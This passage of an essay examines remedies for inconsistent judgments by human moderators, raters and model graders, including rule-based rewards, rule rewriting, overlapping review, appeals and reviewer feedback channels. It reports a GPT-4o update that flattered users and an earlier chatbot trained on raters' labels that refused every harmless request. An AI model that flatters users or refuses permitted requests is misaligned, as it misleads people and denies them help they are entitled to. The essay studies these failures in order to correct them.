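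The board has since tightened the process. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023, with later updates) reports that judges now have ten days to say whether they will correct an error, and that officials say compliance is high. This shows that judges accept the memos, but not that the memos catch the errors the court would catch. The board still refuses to study how consistent its judges are with one another because it thinks judges should be independent, an argument an AI company could hardly make about its moderators.

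Ho and Sherman (2017), in *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness*, reviewed research on seven ways to manage frontline decisions. Ongoing methods such as peer review and monitoring seemed to work better than audits and appeals after the fact, although the evidence was thin. The veterans' program intervened before decisions went out and still failed, so intervening early isn't enough.

A platform could copy the King County trial fairly closely. One day a week, two moderators would decide the same reports separately, compare their answers and send the disputed ones to whoever writes the rules. Because of this overlap, the pair would decide a tenth fewer reports each week. FanBase would have to lower its weekly target from 500 reports to 450, or peer review would add to the caseload it was supposed to compensate for.

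Raters would need paid time to talk and a way to reach the people who write their instructions. GlobalLogic's consensus meetings let raters talk, but only to settle one rating. In King County, disagreement was useful because it showed which parts of the code were unclear. Someone who knows the rule's purpose also has to take part, since colleagues who learn only from each other may all adopt the same mistaken reading.

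King County later began requiring restaurants to display ratings based on their inspections, and inspectors then cited fewer critical violations. Independent contractors who observed the same kinds of risk without reporting to the restaurants found no matching improvement, which suggests that inspectors had become more lenient. Moderators might similarly become reluctant to confirm violations if each one started to count toward a permanent ban.

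### Replacing a broad judgment with small ones

OpenAI tried a different remedy in 2024, partly because its raters had judged poorly where their instructions gave no guidance. When ranking replies to users who mentioned self-harm, some raters favored those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Correcting such a preference often requires collecting new labels, which is slow and expensive.

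Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, instead divided OpenAI's example policy into statements that are either true or false of a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user's request". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. If φᵢ is that probability for statement *i* and *wᵢ* is its weight, then

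total reward = reward for helpfulness + Σ*wᵢφᵢ*

When a reply should refuse a request, an apology raises its total score and a lecture lowers it. If the policy changes, the developer can rewrite a statement or refit the weights, which takes a few minutes on a laptop. The researchers labelled only 518 replies themselves to tune the grader's prompts.

The study compared three chatbots. One had learned only from helpfulness labels, another had also learned from raters' safety labels, and the third used the rule-based reward. Researchers then judged the replies without knowing which chatbot had written each one.

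| Safety training | Replies without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Raters' labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rule-based reward gave the best balance, but the chatbot trained on raters' labels was the safest. F1 gives unsafe replies and needless refusals equal weight, so a company that feared unsafe replies much more could reasonably prefer that chatbot.

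An earlier version trained on raters' labels had refused every harmless request in the test. The researchers traced this to their instructions, which asked raters to collect varied replies to each request but didn't specify how often a harmless request should come with a refusal marked as bad. Only a third of the harmless requests did, so the reward model's training data rewarded refusals three times as often as it penalized them. These labels made up just 1 percent of that data. The researchers added more examples of bad refusals before making the comparison in the table.

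The experiment doesn't show that narrower rules would make human raters more faithful, because it also replaced the raters with a model and applied the rules directly in training. The human raters had detailed guidelines too. The method also needs an accurate grader. The largest grader agreed with the researchers' labels 94 percent of the time, and the smallest only 44 percent.

Mu and colleagues expect the method to be harder to use for tasks such as essay writing, where quality is hard to reduce to explicit statements. People report violations more often when they see only a list of features, so a company should also compare the weighted total with people's judgments of the whole reply. If the person writing the statements forgets that users live in different countries, the grader could reward replies that give the US hotline every time, more consistently than the raters did.

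### Borrowing from the interpretation of statutes

Readers can also each find a rule clear but interpret it differently. Courts have long had this problem with statutes and have developed conventions for reading them. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tried some of these conventions on 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's published principles for Claude.

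They first asked five language models whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model's answer differed from the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the answers differed in over 85 percent of conversations.

He and colleagues then tested 12 methods of interpretation on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, each time telling all five models to use the same method. One method was to read the rule narrowly, close to its literal words, and another was to read it broadly, according to its purpose. The models disagreed most, or nearly so, when they had no shared method, but the method that helped most varied from rule to rule.

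Their other approach was to rewrite the rule. One model judged each conversation 12 times, using a different method of interpretation each time, while another model proposed new wordings that would bring the 12 verdicts together. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy. If a share *p* of the verdicts is "complies", then

entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

The disagreement score is 0 when all 12 verdicts match and 1 when they split evenly. The rule "minimize overall threats to humanity" started at an average of 0.41, equivalent to one dissenter among the 12 in every conversation. After rewriting, it fell to 0.03, equivalent to one dissenter in about every twelfth conversation. The other four rewritten rules also improved greatly.

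Some of this agreement may have come from making the rules easier to satisfy. One original rule said that a reply must "discourage and oppose" torture, and the new version says it must not "promote or condone" it. A reply that helps someone with a spreadsheet does nothing to oppose torture, so a literal reader could fail it under the old wording, but everyone would pass it under the new one. A neutral description of torture would probably pass too, even if the rule's author had wanted the chatbot to condemn it. Seven people checked the rewritten rules, and most saw no substantial change in meaning in the versions the researchers selected. The researchers acknowledge that agreement doesn't guarantee the result the rule's author wanted.

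All the judges in these tests were language models, and the 12 interpreters of the rewritten rules were one model following different instructions. People may not stick to an assigned method of interpretation, especially if they have 20 seconds per case. A developer could test the rewritten rules on people by randomly assigning raters the old or new wording, then comparing their labels with each other and with the rule writers' decisions.

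### A clear rule and a famous photograph

In September 2016 Facebook removed a Vietnam War photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl, Phan Thi Kim Phuc, running from a napalm attack that had burned her. A Norwegian writer, Tom Egeland, had included it in a post about photographs that changed the history of war. Facebook also removed it from the Facebook pages of the newspaper Aftenposten and Norway's prime minister, Erna Solberg. After an international outcry, the company restored the picture because of its historical importance.

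The removal probably resulted from training rather than drift. Two former employees told Reuters that Facebook's trainers had used this photograph as an example of what to remove, because it showed a naked child in distress who had not consented. Reviewers who followed their training made the same mistake each time someone posted the picture, so a second moderator would have agreed with the first, and an auditor who compared the decision with the guidelines would have marked it correct.

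A ban on all images of naked children protects children without asking moderators to judge the merits of each picture, and people who share abusive images can't get around it by claiming a historical purpose. But it gives moderators no way to act on the obvious difference between abuse and a record of war. Facebook announced the following month that it would allow more newsworthy material that broke its standards. This restored some discretion, because someone had to decide what counted as newsworthy.

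The same tradeoff applies to reviewers. Narrow rules suit questions where the designers can foresee nearly every case, such as whether a refusal includes an apology. Where they can't, reviewers need enough time to notice an odd case and a way to send it to someone who can make an exception.

### Second opinions, written reasons and precedents

Overlapping review, in which several people decide the same case separately, works well against random mistakes. If three moderators are each wrong in 20 percent of cases, and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote is wrong in about 10 percent. If half of those mistakes instead come from a misreading that all three share, the majority is wrong in 13 percent of cases, and adding more moderators who share it cannot bring the figure below 10 percent.

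Combining several raters' answers worked for photographs of dogs, but it can't correct raters who all copy the same AI suggestion. Having several reviewers judge the same case is therefore better for finding unclear rules than for correcting a habit the whole team shares. Reviewing every case three times would triple the work, but doing so for a random 5 percent would add only 10 percent. Choosing reviewers from different teams or contractors would make them less likely to share the same habits.

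Outside experts bring different habits, but they are expensive. *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government* reports a three-year randomized trial in which 336 scientific experts agreed to comment on US patent applications. Their comments influenced examiners, but the effects were weaker and the costs higher than supporters of the idea had expected.

Written reasons are supposed to make reviewers think and let others find their mistakes. The veterans' cases support the idea that they help others find mistakes. The GAO found that the court sent back about 80 percent of the decisions it heard over three years, often because the board had not explained its findings adequately. The court would have had far less to examine if a judge had written only "denied". The board's own reviewers read the same explanations and objected much less often, so written reasons help little unless someone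 is willing to read them critically.

Requiring reasons can also push reviewers toward the easier decision, as the extra work of correcting an AI system's figures did. A company could avoid this by asking for a reason in a random 5 percent of cases, after the reviewer has decided, regardless of the decision. A FanBase moderator with 500 reports a week would write 25 short explanations. At two minutes each, they would take 50 minutes, or about 2 percent of the working week. Escalation staff could write reasons for every police referral, but they would also need to explain a sample of the alerts they dismissed.

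Precedents would let reviewers reuse these explanations. Ho and Sherman report that judges in one American disability benefits office received a summary of relevant court decisions twice a year and said their own decisions improved, though this is only the judges' impression. King County's new standards for disputed parts of its health code worked a little like precedents, but the trial didn't test them separately. For AI, He and colleagues point to a method by Chen and Zhang that uses past decisions to guide both people and models.

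A moderator with seconds to decide can't search an archive, so the software would have to show one or two similar cases next to the post. If the earlier decision was wrong, everyone who sees it may repeat the mistake, so a platform needs a way to overturn precedents. Raters may also copy a displayed precedent, as they do with AI suggestions.

### Workload limits and appeals

Lighter workloads are better supported than most of these remedies, but the evidence comes from the studies of patent examiners and Israeli judges. The veterans' board, by contrast, decided 62 percent more cases in 2018 (85,288) than in 2017 (52,661), and reported an accuracy rate of 94 percent for 2018. Because of how the board measured accuracy, that figure doesn't show that the faster pace did no harm.

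For moderators, a limit on the number of cases could fail if software takes the easy ones, because the remaining cases take longer. A limit on hours of review, with a minimum time available for each type of case, would be safer. Raters who are paid per item need to earn as much per hour for slow, careful comparisons as for quick ones. Either change costs money, and a company that won't hire more people has to review fewer cases or accept longer delays. Neither change would help a reviewer who has enough time but has to apply a bad rule.

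A useful and relatively inexpensive experiment would be to give randomly chosen moderators fewer cases for a month. People who don't know which moderators had extra time should then judge a sample of the decisions again. The sample should include posts that moderators left up, because otherwise the experiment would miss any increase in leniency.

Appeals have a poor record of making officials more consistent, although they can help individuals. Ho and Sherman describe research on Social Security in which people were more likely to appeal the decisions of harsh judges, but the appeals body did not disproportionately reverse judges whose decisions were far from the norm. In New York, restaurant inspection scores were about as inconsistent after appeal hearings as before. The US immigration appeals board also failed to make judges more uniform, because the cases that reached it were unrepresentative.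 It deferred more to the original judge when its workload was higher, so caseload pressure can affect appeals as well as front-line decisions.

An immigration judge can avoid most scrutiny by granting the applicant some form of relief. A moderator whose manager counts reversals has a similar incentive to make the decision that people are less likely to appeal. On a platform where users mainly appeal removals, that means leaving doubtful posts up. Reversal rates are already a poor measure of errors, and making them a target would make them worse.

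Appeals could limit drift only if the people who hear them looked for patterns across cases and reported those patterns to both the reviewers and the rule writers. They would also need a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed. The sample matters most for dismissed alerts and preference labels, which no one would naturally appeal.

### Getting doubts to the people who decide

Reviewers often notice that a rule or a product is wrong before anyone measures the problem. In one well-documented case, OpenAI overrode such doubts about its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made ChatGPT flatter its users.

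Before a launch, OpenAI had specialists talk to the new model at length, in what staff called "vibe checks". The specialists were experienced model designers who knew the company's rules for model behavior well. OpenAI later wrote that some of them had said the model "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of its launch tests measured it.

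OpenAI launched a new version of GPT‑4o despite a few people's unfavorable impressions, because it had done well on the standard evaluations and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday the sycophancy was clear enough for the company to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

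OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches over behavior problems, even when the evidence is qualitative and user tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to add tests for sycophancy.

That is a sensible response, but it is based on one launch that went wrong. Testers may have had equally vague doubts about updates that turned out fine, and a company that stopped for every such doubt would release very little. A better rule might be to require someone to investigate each doubt before launch and try to turn it into a test. In this case, a few hundred conversations with users who were plainly mistaken might have revealed the flattery.

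These testers worked close to the people who made the decision, and the metrics still outweighed their concerns. Contracted raters are much further away. A channel for raters would have to protect those who use it from losing work, and reach someone who can change the instructions. The contractor shouldn't be able to filter the reports, because some of them will be about the contractor. The weekly meetings in King County are the closest to a successful test, since inspectors' disagreements there led to new standards and training. For escalation staff, the equivalent would be a right to send a disputed threat to someone outside the normal chain of command.

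The labels in the table are provisional, because companies rarely publish such tests and small studies are easy to miss.

| Remedy | Status | Result so far | What it would need in AI review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Tested only elsewhere | Food inspectors found 17 to 19 percent more violations and became more consistent | Paid time, a lower case target and contact with rule writers |
| Quality review of draft decisions | Tested only elsewhere | No appreciable effect on appeals or reversals | Strict, independent checkers whose findings lead to corrections |
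| Rule-based rewards | Tested in AI review, with a model as grader | Better balance between safety and needless refusals | Qualities that fit true-or-false statements, and an accurate grader |
| Shared methods of interpretation and reworded rules | Tested in AI review, on models only | Less disagreement, with some risk of changing the rule | A trial with human raters that also checks the authors' intent |
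| Overlapping review | Tested in AI review, on simple labelling | Reduces random mistakes but not shared ones | Reviewers with different habits, at least for a sample of cases |
| Written reasons | Tested in AI review in one form | Extra work for rejecting AI output led people to accept more errors | The same effort for either decision, and a critical reader |
| Precedents | Proposed, with an early method for people and models | Benefits judges reported their own improvement | Quick access to similar cases and a way to overturn bad ones |
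| Workload limits | Tested only elsewhere | More time or fewer cases changed decisions by patent examiners and judges | Limits based on time and difficulty, and money for more staff |
| Appeals | Tested only elsewhere | Little improvement in consistency | Random checks of decisions that nobody appeals |
| Channels from reviewers to rule writers | Proposed | OpenAI promised changes after overriding its testers' doubts | Protection for reviewers and a duty to investigate what they report |
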